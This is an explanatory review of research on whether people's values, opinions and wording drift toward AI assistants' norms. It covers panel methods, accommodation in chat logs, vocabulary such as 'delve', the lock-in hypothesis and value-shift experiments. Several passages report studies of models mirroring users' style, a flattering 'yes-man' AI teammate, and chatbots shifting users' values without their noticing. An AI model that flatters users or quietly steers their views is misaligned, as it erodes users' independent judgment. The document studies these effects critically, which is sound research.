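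The most popular fix is the *random-intercept* version. It splits each score into the person's long-run average and the deviation from it at each wave, then relates only the deviations to one another. It needs at least three waves.

Illy, Bobba and colleagues (2026), in *The longitudinal interplay between acculturation and intergroup contact in adolescence*, used this model on data from 740 majority and 244 minority teenagers in Italy. Majority teenagers who generally wanted minorities to adopt Italian ways reported more negative contact with them, which is a difference between people. There was also a change within people. After majority teenagers had more positive contact at school than was usual for them, they became less inclined to want minorities to adopt Italian ways. Illy and colleagues treat a within-person effect of 0.12 as large, so the false 0.13 in the example above would look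 like an important discovery.

The repair has a drawback. According to Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, defenders of the older model point out that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences, which the newer random-intercept model sets aside. This matters for AI because many people had used chatbots for years before any panel began. If they drifted in the first year and then stopped changing, the random-intercept model would treat the result as a stable trait.

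Neither version establishes cause by itself. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) explains that following the same people removes the influence of stable traits, provided their effects are constant, but not the influence of circumstances that change during the study. A new job, for example, might make someone use an assistant more and also make their judgments more businesslike. Randomly assigning people to use AI or not would address this problem, and could show the average effect even if each person were measured only once. A panel is better suited to showing how a change unfolds and for whom.

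### Four correlations between a user and a model

To apply profile fit to both sides, researchers put the same set of questions to a person and a model at two times. Let H0 and H1 be the human's earlier and later answers, and A0 and A1 the model's. Each side's earlier answers serve as a *frozen reference* for the other:

human movement toward the AI = r(H1, A0) − r(H0, A0)

AI movement toward the human = r(H0, A1) − r(H0, A0)

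With invented numbers, the four correlations might look like this:

| | Model's earlier answers (A0) | Model's later answers (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| **User's earlier answers (H0)** | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **User's later answers (H1)** | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The user moved toward the model's old position by 0.08, and the model moved toward the user's old position by 0.05, but agreement between them rose by 0.20. The remaining 0.07 comes from later answers that the two share but that neither gave before. Both may have taken in the same news, or they may have reached a new view in conversation. The four correlations can't distinguish these explanations. Attributing the whole 0.20 to the user would give an estimate more than twice the user's actual movement.

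The arithmetic is simpler for a single question on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose researchers also ask comparable people who don't use AI.

| | Start | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Model | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Comparable non-users | 40 | 46 | +6 |

The gap between user and model shrank from 30 points to 10. The user moved 10 points toward the model's old answer of 70, and the model moved 10 points toward the user's old answer of 40, so each closed half of the 20 points. But non-users also rose by 6 points. Subtracting this general trend leaves 10 − 6 = 4 points of the user's change.

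Those 4 points measure the effect of using AI only if the user would otherwise have changed as much as the non-users did. People who take up AI may already have been changing faster, in which case 4 is too high. Non-users also read emails, articles and posts that AI helped write. If that reading moved them toward the model, AI also caused some of their 6-point change, and 4 is too low.

To find out why the model moved 10 points, researchers can also ask the same questions of a copy of the assistant that has no memory of this user. If the copy also went from 70 to 60, the company's update explains the whole change and the assistant did not adapt to this person. If the copy fell only to 64, the remaining 4 points came from personalisation.

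A researcher who keeps a model's weights can give the old model a better questionnaire years later, which nobody can do with the Belgium of 2011. The researcher also has to keep the instructions and settings that shaped the model's answers, and start it with an empty memory. Models that run only on a company's servers are less dependable as references, because the company can withdraw them, leaving only the stored answers. Stored answers are also all that remain for people, because a researcher in 2028 can't put new questions to users as they were in 2026.

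### What can pass for movement

Correlation ignores the overall level of the answers and how widely they spread. Suppose a user answers three questions with 2, 3 and 4, and the model answers 7, 8 and 9. The correlation between them is 1. If the user's answers rise to 5, 6 and 7, the user has moved more than half the distance to the model, but the correlation is still 1. Similarly, a cautious person's answers of 4, 5 and 6 correlate perfectly with the answers 0, 5 and 10 from someone with extreme views. A study therefore needs to measure the distance on each question as well as the overall correlation.

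Fit also starts high, because people agree about a great deal. *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* (2025) tested 100 Belgians and 101 recent Turkish migrants on four kinds of situation. People whose emotions fitted one culture's pattern usually fitted the other's too, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.99 between the two fit scores. Language models learned from human writing, so a user and a model will agree on most questions before they interact. A user who became more typical of other people could therefore appear to have moved toward the AI.

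One remedy is to subtract the average human answer to each question before correlating. Take four questions, rated from 0 to 10:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average non-user | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| User | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The user's raw fit with the model is 0.80, which looks like close agreement. After subtracting the human averages, the user's profile is 0, +1, −1, 0 and the model's is 0, −2, +2, 0, so their correlation is −1. Wherever the two differ from the average person, they differ in opposite directions. Only this second fit measures whether the user shares what is distinctive about the AI norm. Researchers should use the human averages from the first wave throughout, or a shift in the population will look like a shift in the user.

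Researchers can also compare each user with a model that person has never used, just as conversation researchers compare real pairs of speakers with mismatched ones. Someone who has used one company's assistant for a year should move toward that assistant's distinctive answers if the assistant is influencing them. If they move just as far toward a rival's distinctive answers, the cause is more likely something that affects everybody.

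A change in noise can also look like movement. Random error lowers correlations, so a user who answers more carefully the second time will seem to have moved closer to the model. If the user's true fit with the model is 0.70, and the share of signal in their answers rises from 60 to 80 percent, the observed fit rises from 0.70 × √0.60 = 0.54 to 0.70 × √0.80 = 0.63. Asking the model each question more times in the second wave and averaging its answers also raises the observed fit.

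A related error arises when researchers select people whose first score was extreme. Suppose average fit is 0.60 and a study follows users who scored 0.30. If first and second scores correlate at only 0.25, those users will average 0.60 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.60) = 0.525 the next time, even if nobody has changed. This is *regression to the mean*. It could be a serious problem here, since the Belgian and Turkish study found that a person's emotional fit in one kind of situation was only weakly related to their fit in another. Its reliability scores for emotional fit were 0.17 and 0.25, while researchers usually want at least 0.70. Asking everyone the questions twice within a few days at each wave would show how much of the movement is noise.

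As with the Vancouver Index, questions can change meaning. In the study of Turkish Belgians' fit with Turkey, De Leersnyder and colleagues dropped the emotion "resigned" because some participants understood it as embracing *kismet*, or fate, which is viewed positively in Turkish culture. Words such as "helpful" or "safe" could likewise change meaning for people who use assistants for a year. Illy and colleagues checked for such changes statistically, by testing whether the items related to the underlying attitude in the same way at each wave. Questions about concrete cases reduce the risk. Dropping every item whose meaning shifts can hide some of the change that a study is meant to measure.

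People who fit a group's pattern in one respect may not fit it in another. Participants in the Belgian and Turkish study also described the same events in interviews, and their words were sorted into 64 categories. Language distinguished the two groups in all four kinds of situation, which emotion ratings did not. In unpleasant situations, Turkish migrants whose emotions were closer to the Belgian pattern tended to use language further from the Belgian pattern (correlations of −0.27 and −0.25). So a user who has begun to write like a chatbot may not have begun to judge like one.

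### Whether a model has a norm to drift toward

All of this assumes that a model's default answers are stable enough to serve as a reference. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested this assumption for culture. They compared an American pair of models, GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3, with a Chinese pair, ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0, on eight tasks where East Asians and North Americans tend to differ. They ran each task 100 times for each combination of model and prompt language.

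Neither the country of origin nor the language produced a consistent cultural profile. The American image model drew more objects in its landscapes than the Chinese one (11.5 against 8.1 on average), the reverse of the human pattern. When describing a scene, the Chinese model mentioned more background objects (12.3 against 8.7), which matches the human pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "machine culture" of their own, which is unstable and depends on the prompt.

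Their own figures seem more orderly in at least one task. The models had to pick the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. A higher score means more pairing by relationship (the seagull with the sky) than by category (the seagull with the dog). Averaged over both models, the language of the prompt made no difference, with scores of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But each model showed a clear effect, in opposite directions. GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, while ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. So the models don't share one norm, but each may have a fairly regular one in each language, which is enough for a reference if researchers record which model and language their participants use.

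In another task, ERNIE answered in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, positive states. It gave every state the top rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a relentlessly positive "service persona" produced by training on human feedback, but they did not test a version without that training. Such answers are stable, but they can't be used to calculate profile fit, because with no spread in the model's ratings, the formula for r divides by zero.

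In the case study by Bravansky and colleagues, how closely GPT-4o's answers matched people's depended on the form of the question. They asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It either picked an option directly, reasoned first, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial or a social media post. They scored how similar its answers were to those of real people in each country. For China, the similarity was 0.60 with direct answers, 0.68 with reasoning and 0.65 in the longer pieces. The order was the same for the other three countries.

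These differences are modest, and the margins of error around the direct and reasoned scores overlap for every country. The format had a much larger effect on whether the model took a position. Between 29 and 40 percent of the longer pieces gave no answer that the researchers could classify, compared with under 2 percent of the direct answers. The experiment measured how well GPT-4o imitates four nationalities, not how it answers by default. Both studies used a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so their figures don't describe current assistants.

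Even so, they show that a researcher can't establish an AI norm by asking each question once. Most people meet a model's opinions in advice, drafts and summaries, where the model may hedge or say nothing definite, rather than as a choice between two options. The reference should come from the kinds of request that users make, in their language, with several wordings and many repetitions. The variation across wordings limits what a study can detect. If rephrasing a question shifts the model's answer by 10 points, a user's 4-point move toward one version of that answer is not good evidence of drift.

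## Records of real use: conversations, topics and vocabulary

Tracking people with repeated questionnaires takes years. Chat logs, podcasts and newspapers already exist, include far more people than any panel, and show what people do when no researcher is questioning them. Researchers have used these records to look for changes within single conversations, over months of use and across whole populations.

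### How to measure accommodation

Linguists call it *accommodation* when a speaker adjusts their wording or style toward or away from a conversation partner's. Most studies measure it with function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. People need these words whatever the topic and rarely choose them on purpose.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, began by calculating what share of the words in each message fell into each of ten such categories. They then compared every user message with the assistant's previous message, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two messages use the categories in the same proportions. Finally, they compared the same user message with an assistant message picked at random from somebody else's conversation. The difference estimates accommodation:

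accommodation = similarity to own partner − similarity to a mismatched partner

Suppose a user's messages have a similarity of 0.80 to the replies from their own assistant and 0.74 to the replies from a stranger's assistant. Most of the 0.80 then comes from both sides writing ordinary English, and only the 0.06 difference could be accommodation.

Leaving out the subtraction can reverse a study's conclusion. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared AI agents and humans in *reference games*, in which partners describe objects for each other to pick out. Between 95 and 100 percent of the AI agents' turns shared wording with their partner's, but the share was just as high for mismatched agents that had never played together. Among human pairs, the share rose from about 10 percent in the first rounds to over 30 percent by round 30, while mismatched humans stayed near zero. Only the humans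 had adapted to their particular partner, even though their raw score was much lower.

Chen and colleagues also present the mismatched pairs as a control for topic, but the user and assistant in a mismatched pair were usually discussing different things. A user and an assistant discussing a divorce will both write "she" and "you" more often than an assistant helping someone else fix a spreadsheet. Some of what remains after the subtraction may therefore come from the shared topic.

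Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation with each assistant message and the user message before it to see how much the assistant adapted.

### Who adapts during a conversation

They applied this method to 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off. Users adapted more slowly, with their use of interpersonal pronouns becoming more like the assistant's over the following turns. Categories tied to the topic showed no such trend. In 500 human telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, similarity between the speakers tended to fall as the call went on.

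The statistical significance of the gradual change in users depends on the version of the analysis. The change just missed the usual threshold in one version (p = 0.056) and easily passed it in another (p = 0.003). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to which random messages served as mismatched partners. They repeated the main analysis with ten different random draws and report that the trend held.

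Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a simpler measure on many more conversations. It asks how much likelier a speaker B is to use a type of word when the partner A has just used it:

convergence of B to A = P(B uses it, given that A just did) − P(B uses it)

If a user writes a negation in 30 percent of all replies, but in 38 percent of replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.08. Blevins calculated scores for up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages, and for two collections of English conversations between people.

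| Who adapts to whom (English) | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People seeking technical help, to their helpers | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| Helpers to the people seeking help | 0.020 | 0.103 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to them about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns. It also adapted more than its users did in the other seven languages (French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish), although Blevins had no human conversations in those languages for comparison.

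The noun scores probably exaggerate the model's adaptation. An assistant asked for a pizza recipe can hardly avoid the word "pizza", but the user can reply "thanks, and for six people?" without repeating it. Message length may also inflate the scores for function words, because long questions may get long answers, and a long message is more likely to contain any given type of word.

Blevins measured how strongly each reply responds to the message before it and found no steady rise over the course of a conversation. Of 32 trends across languages, speakers and word types, 10 were statistically significant, and they ran in both directions. This result may be compatible with the gradual convergence that Chen and colleagues found, because a speaker who takes the same small step toward a partner at every turn will still end up closer. But the two studies also used different models, and Chen and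 colleagues found gradual convergence only in pronouns.

An earlier experiment suggests that training on human ratings is not why the model matches its users so readily. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) had sixteen models write the next turn in existing human dialogues. The models often matched the style of the dialogue far more closely than the original human speaker had. However, models with instruction training did so less than models without it, and larger models did so less than smaller ones. Much of the matching may come from predicting text that fits what came before.

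### Games, cultures and an AI teammate

Chat logs can't show how the same people would have behaved with a human partner. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, tested this with a cooperative game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. Each participant played with a language model or with another person. People changed their strategy when their partner was a model, whether or not they knew this. An earlier workshop version reports more self-referential language in games with models, and effects that varied with what players believed about their partner. The model's behaviour therefore seems to be enough to change how people play, though their beliefs about their partner may affect how they change.

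People can adapt to a model without reaching an understanding with it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs as they described abstract figures to each other. Human partners in such games usually settle on a shared name for each figure. The human pairs and the AI pairs both formed such conventions, but the mixed pairs did not.

Accommodation may also vary with culture. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, studied conversations from PRISM, a collection in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with various models. They scored each exchange separately for over 100 categories of words:

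style match = 1 − |user's share − model's share| / (user's share + model's share)

If 6 percent of the user's words and 4 percent of the model's are pronouns, the match is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. To find out who was following whom, the study used a *Granger test*, which checks whether one side's word use at one turn helps predict the other side's at the next. Depending on the cultural group, the model followed the user in 47 to 81 percent of word categories, and the user followed the model in 18 to 46 percent. Users from cultures rated more "indulgent", meaning freer in satisfying desires, followed the model in 46 percent of categories, compared with 19 percent for users from more restrained cultures.

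The order agrees with the WildChat studies, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Chang and Wang used no mismatched pairs, and PRISM conversations average between three and four exchanges, which is very short for a time-series test. Chang and Wang also report that styles converged over time in 58 of 98 categories, but they counted a category as converging if its similarity rose faster than the average across categories, which roughly half of any set of categories will do.

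All these studies observed people for minutes. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over five weeks. Each team held a weekly online discussion of about ten minutes with the same AI teammate. In nine teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quieter members to speak. Students used more social language toward the encouraging version, but with so few teams the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.095). It was present in the first session and did not grow.

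Students adjusted their tone to the encouraging version even though they rated it as less helpful in every session. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet their ratings of their own teams' collaboration started lower than those of the other teams and ended higher. Nixon and colleagues can't tell whether the AI helped these teams work together or whether the students bonded over putting up with it.

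### Why a population can change when its members do not

The longest record of individual users covers six months. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) analysed the conversations of 11,905 people who began using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, along with a daily sample of conversations from all new users over the same months.

In the daily sample, the length of users' sentences and the number of messages they sent per conversation both rose by about half. Simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 percent of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6 to nearly 12 percent. These figures alone would suggest that people were learning to use the chatbot for harder work.

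Individual users changed only about a third as much as the population did. Their messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2 percent. Frequent users were already very different from occasional ones in their earliest conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson also grouped people who used Copilot on only a few days by when they had started, and found that those who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. The newcomers had therefore shifted the population average, a *composition effect* that may also explain the swing in opinions about cheating in the Deggendorf survey.

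A small example with invented numbers shows how it works:

| | Early joiners (100 people) | Later joiners (100 people) | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence in April | 10.0 | not yet users | 10.0 |
| Words per sentence in September | 10.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |

The average rose by 24 percent, although the early joiners changed by only 8 percent and the later joiners not at all. Of the 2.4-word rise, 0.4 came from the early joiners' own change (half the users times 0.8) and 2.0 came from the arrival of people who already wrote longer sentences (half the users times 4). New arrivals can also hide a change. If the newcomers had written sentences of 9.2 words, the average would have stayed at 10 despite the change in the early joiners.

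These flat trajectories are evidence against large, steady changes in how people use a chatbot, but they don't rule out drift. Hicke and Tomlinson measured sentence length, the kind of task and the subject, but not users' opinions or how closely their style resembled Copilot's. They also averaged over users, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, whom they cite, found that how users phrase requests settles within the first three to five conversations. If people adapt that early, dividing each user's history into quarters would miss most of the change.

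The later joiners' habits are also hard to interpret, because someone who first opened Copilot in September 2024 could have spent the previous year with ChatGPT. In Copilot's records, that person is a newcomer with different habits, even if those habits came from another chatbot. To distinguish such people from those new to AI, researchers would need to know each person's experience with all AI systems.

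*Adopt ≠ Adapt* also shows that the WildChat users in the accommodation studies are not typical, which limits what those studies can show. Programming made up about 15 percent of occasional users' conversations on WildChat and 5 percent on Copilot. For creative writing, the shares were 22 and 3.5 percent. WildChat also attracted many experts, and some of its traffic came from software sending thousands of near-identical requests.

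### The lock-in hypothesis

Small shifts in the same direction across millions of people could narrow the range of ideas in a society. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way this could happen. Models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back. Users treat the model's answer as independent confirmation and grow more confident. Developers then train the next model on what these more confident users say, so each round counts the same evidence again.

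In their mathematical model, one AI talks with many people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group fails to reach the truth, however much evidence its members collect, if

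(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but that depends on the weight the AI gives each person staying the same as the number of people grows. If the AI instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the left side shrinks to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. Nobody has measured these weights for a real assistant. The theorem also concerns a question with a correct answer, and many questions of value may not have one.

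They looked for signs of the loop in a year of WildChat conversations from 167,062 users. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas as leaves and broad themes near the trunk. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and t the number in that branch, then

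diversity = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log T

The diversity score is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, an average T/t of 1,000 gives a score of 0.5. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then examined the dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches, though not every alternative measure showed this. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who was writing. All six measures of diversity fell after version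 changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Several other things could cause these bends. A new version may be better at some tasks, so the same people may use it for a narrower range of tasks. It may also attract different users, another composition effect, although the analysis of individual users makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur and describe the evidence as preliminary.

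The measure also records what people write about, which may differ from what they believe. If fewer users ask about religion in March than in February, the diversity of concepts may fall even if nobody's faith has changed. And if users become more alike, this does not show that they are moving toward the AI norm, because Qiu and colleagues did not compare users' messages with the model's default answers.

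### Words typical of ChatGPT

Vocabulary allows a more direct comparison with the model, because researchers can measure which words it prefers. The best-known example is "delve". *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports in its review that the use of "delve" in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500 percent between 2022 and 2024.

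Written text can't show whether people have adopted the word. In a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature*, almost 30 percent of 1,600 researchers said they used generative AI to help write manuscripts, so the software itself may have produced much of the rise. The same problem affects *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which found that in most of the languages, equivalents of words such as "emphasize" and "innovative" became more common in news writing after ChatGPT's release, while matched comparison words did not. Events in one country can't easily explain such a broad pattern, but journalists may have either adopted the words themselves or used AI to write.

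Unscripted speech avoids most of this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; enlarged in 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. To find words typical of GPT models, the researchers had the models edit texts from before ChatGPT and recorded which words they added. For each of these words, they then built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of neutral words whose combined frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The mixture's frequency after the release estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT.

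| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its control, 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls (13 of them clearly), and eight became less common (two of them clearly). "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common after "delve" had declined again.

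Yakura and colleagues tested whether these words were already becoming fashionable and ChatGPT had picked them up from people. They did this by assigning ChatGPT false release dates in various earlier months. For the 28 false dates whose following 18 months ended before the real release, the favoured words showed no acceleration, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't establish whether the podcasters learned the words directly from a chatbot, read them in articles that AI helped write, or heard them from other people.

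*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, shows how fragile such counts can be. It compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. Use of twenty words typical of AI rose by about 23 percent overall, while use of 87 synonyms barely changed. But only five of the twenty words rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose 47 percent, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but the absolute increase was too small to rule out chance.

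The mix of speakers also changed. Anderson and colleagues took the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but the episodes differed in length, so the Lex Fridman podcast supplied 21 percent of the words in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one. If its host and guests already favoured words like "surpass", the average use of those words would have risen even if no speaker's vocabulary had changed. This problem is less likely to affect the much larger study by Yakura and colleagues, because its result for "delve" hardly changed when they removed the podcasts that used the word most.

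Yakura and colleagues also tested experimentally whether a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the AI's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Because the words were assigned at random, the AI's choice must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything unusual about the AI's vocabulary.

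This is good evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot without noticing. It is not yet evidence of drift, because drift has to last and the delay was only three minutes. The podcasts cover years but don't record which speakers used ChatGPT. A study that followed the speech of the same users and non-users for months would show both who used it and whether the change lasted.

### Moving away from the AI style

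Use of "delve" fell below its expected level, which suggests that some people began to avoid it. Once newspapers and social media had identified it as a sign of AI writing, using it could make a person sound lazy or fake. Mezeklieva cites research showing that "delve" declined in academic writing after this publicity, while "significant", another word ChatGPT uses often but one that attracted less attention, kept rising. Such avoidance would be a case of *reaction* in the sense of the 1936 memorandum.

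However, the models changed at the same time. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors, and Yakura and colleagues report that later GPT versions remove the word so often when editing that it becomes rarer than in human writing. Speakers who dropped it may therefore have been avoiding the old AI norm or following the new one. To tell which, a study would need to examine words that people mock but models still favour, and compare speakers with a frozen reference for each model version.

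In Mezeklieva's own experiment, people edited news articles in chains, each trying to make the text read as more clearly human before passing it on. They believed they had to outdo an AI that had already learned earlier editors' tricks. Editors in every chain kept finding changes to make for as long as the experiment ran. But the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, while sentence complexity showed no comparable trend.

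When the editors avoided the AI style, they wrote something plainer than the text they had started with, rather than returning to the language people used before AI. A measure that only records distance from the AI norm would count this as people keeping their own style, even though AI had changed how they wrote. The editors were asked to sound human, though, so the experiment can't show how many writers do this unprompted.

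### Why shared wording is weak evidence about values

People often repeat each other's words when they disagree. A user who rejects an assistant's argument about euthanasia will probably repeat its nouns, and a common answer to "you should not" is "why not?" Blevins found that users converged on ChatGPT clearly more than people converged on each other in only one category, negation (0.081 against −0.005 in everyday dialogues). Those users could have been adopting a more cautious style, but they could equally have been objecting to refusals.

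Chen and colleagues suggest that the convergence in pronouns may reflect a change in how users present themselves, since pronoun use is related to personality. But that relationship is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that a person whose pronouns change during a chat has changed in any deeper way. The topic could also explain the change, because people write "I" more often when a conversation turns to their own lives.

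Words also spread when no value is at stake. The participants who switched from "cup" to "mug" had not changed their minds about anything. Where researchers have measured wording alongside something deeper, the two have often not changed together, as among the Turkish migrants in Belgium. The students in the study by Nixon and colleagues adopted a friendlier tone toward an AI they found unhelpful.

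Some words carry a judgment. Someone who starts to say "tax relief" instead of "tax cut" has picked up the suggestion that taxes are a burden. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations could spread as quietly as "delve" did. To test this with their experiment, researchers could have the AI use one of two terms that imply different judgments, then ask participants about the policy in neutral words, both the same day and some weeks later.

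## Single-session experiments on opinions, values and judgments

Chat logs and podcasts show how people's language changes, but not what the same people would have thought without AI. Researchers can estimate this with experiments that assign some people to use AI and others to do something else. What researchers can conclude about drift depends on whether the AI was answering by default, suggesting text with a slant they had built in, or trying to persuade. Only an AI that answers by default can draw people toward the AI norm, and even then researchers need to know what that norm is.

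### Three chatbots told not to take sides

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, the experiment with 200 US adults, is the most direct test of whether ordinary conversation with an AI changes values. The researchers preregistered it, fixing their analysis in advance. Each participant advised strangers on three real dilemmas in which the stranger's own interests conflicted with those of people close to them. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

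Participants encountered AI only in the second round. Three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma and could not reply to it.

The questionnaire groups values into four families. Openness to change and self-enhancement (such as achievement) make up *personal focus*, while conservation (such as tradition) and self-transcendence (such as care for others) make up *social focus*. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated

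personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

where the weights are the numbers of items. A score of zero means equal weight on both sides.

Compared with the control group, the score on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6 rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations (SD) are about as large as those of earlier experiments that set out to change people's values.

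Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants did not report caring much less about others, although the scoring can make it look that way because it compares each family of values with the person's own average. Suppose someone scores 3 on self-enhancement, 5 on self-transcendence and 4 on the other two families, for an average of 4. If self-enhancement rises to 5, the average rises to 4.5, and self-transcendence falls from 1 point above average to 0.5, even though the person still rates it 5.

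By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. About a third of this narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose by 0.11 while the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The chatbot groups had not fully returned to their starting level, but the control group had also moved without ever chatting, so the remaining change can't be attributed to the chatbots. Groups of 50 are also too small to rule out a lasting effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

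People's values shifted in the same direction, but their rankings of the value families did not become more alike. Right after the chats, these rankings varied slightly more than in the control group, and by the third task there was no detectable difference. People did come to differ less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. Those who reused more of their chatbot's wording in their advice did not show larger shifts in values.

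The study shows that people moved, but not whether they moved toward the AI norm, because it did not measure the three models' value profiles. The researchers point to audits in which commercial models' answers reflect values typical of wealthy Western populations, who give more weight to personal focus. That would fit a pull toward the models. But discussing a stranger's options for ten minutes might make people think more about the stranger's interests, whoever they talk to. A group that talked with another person would help separate these explanations. The chatbot groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round, so extra thinking time may explain some of the effect.

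### Default suggestions and Indian writers

The norm was easier to see in a second experiment with an AI's defaults. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and draft an email asking their boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words to 65 of them, and the others wrote unaided. The researchers considered telling the model to make American suggestions, but found that it already did. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

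Participants accepted only 12 percent of the suggestions, but the accepted suggestions supplied 53 percent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent in the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones to find out which group had moved. Assistance brought Indian essays 0.22 SD closer to unaided American essays, and American essays 0.12 SD closer to unaided Indian ones. A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 91 percent of the unaided essays and 84 percent of the assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

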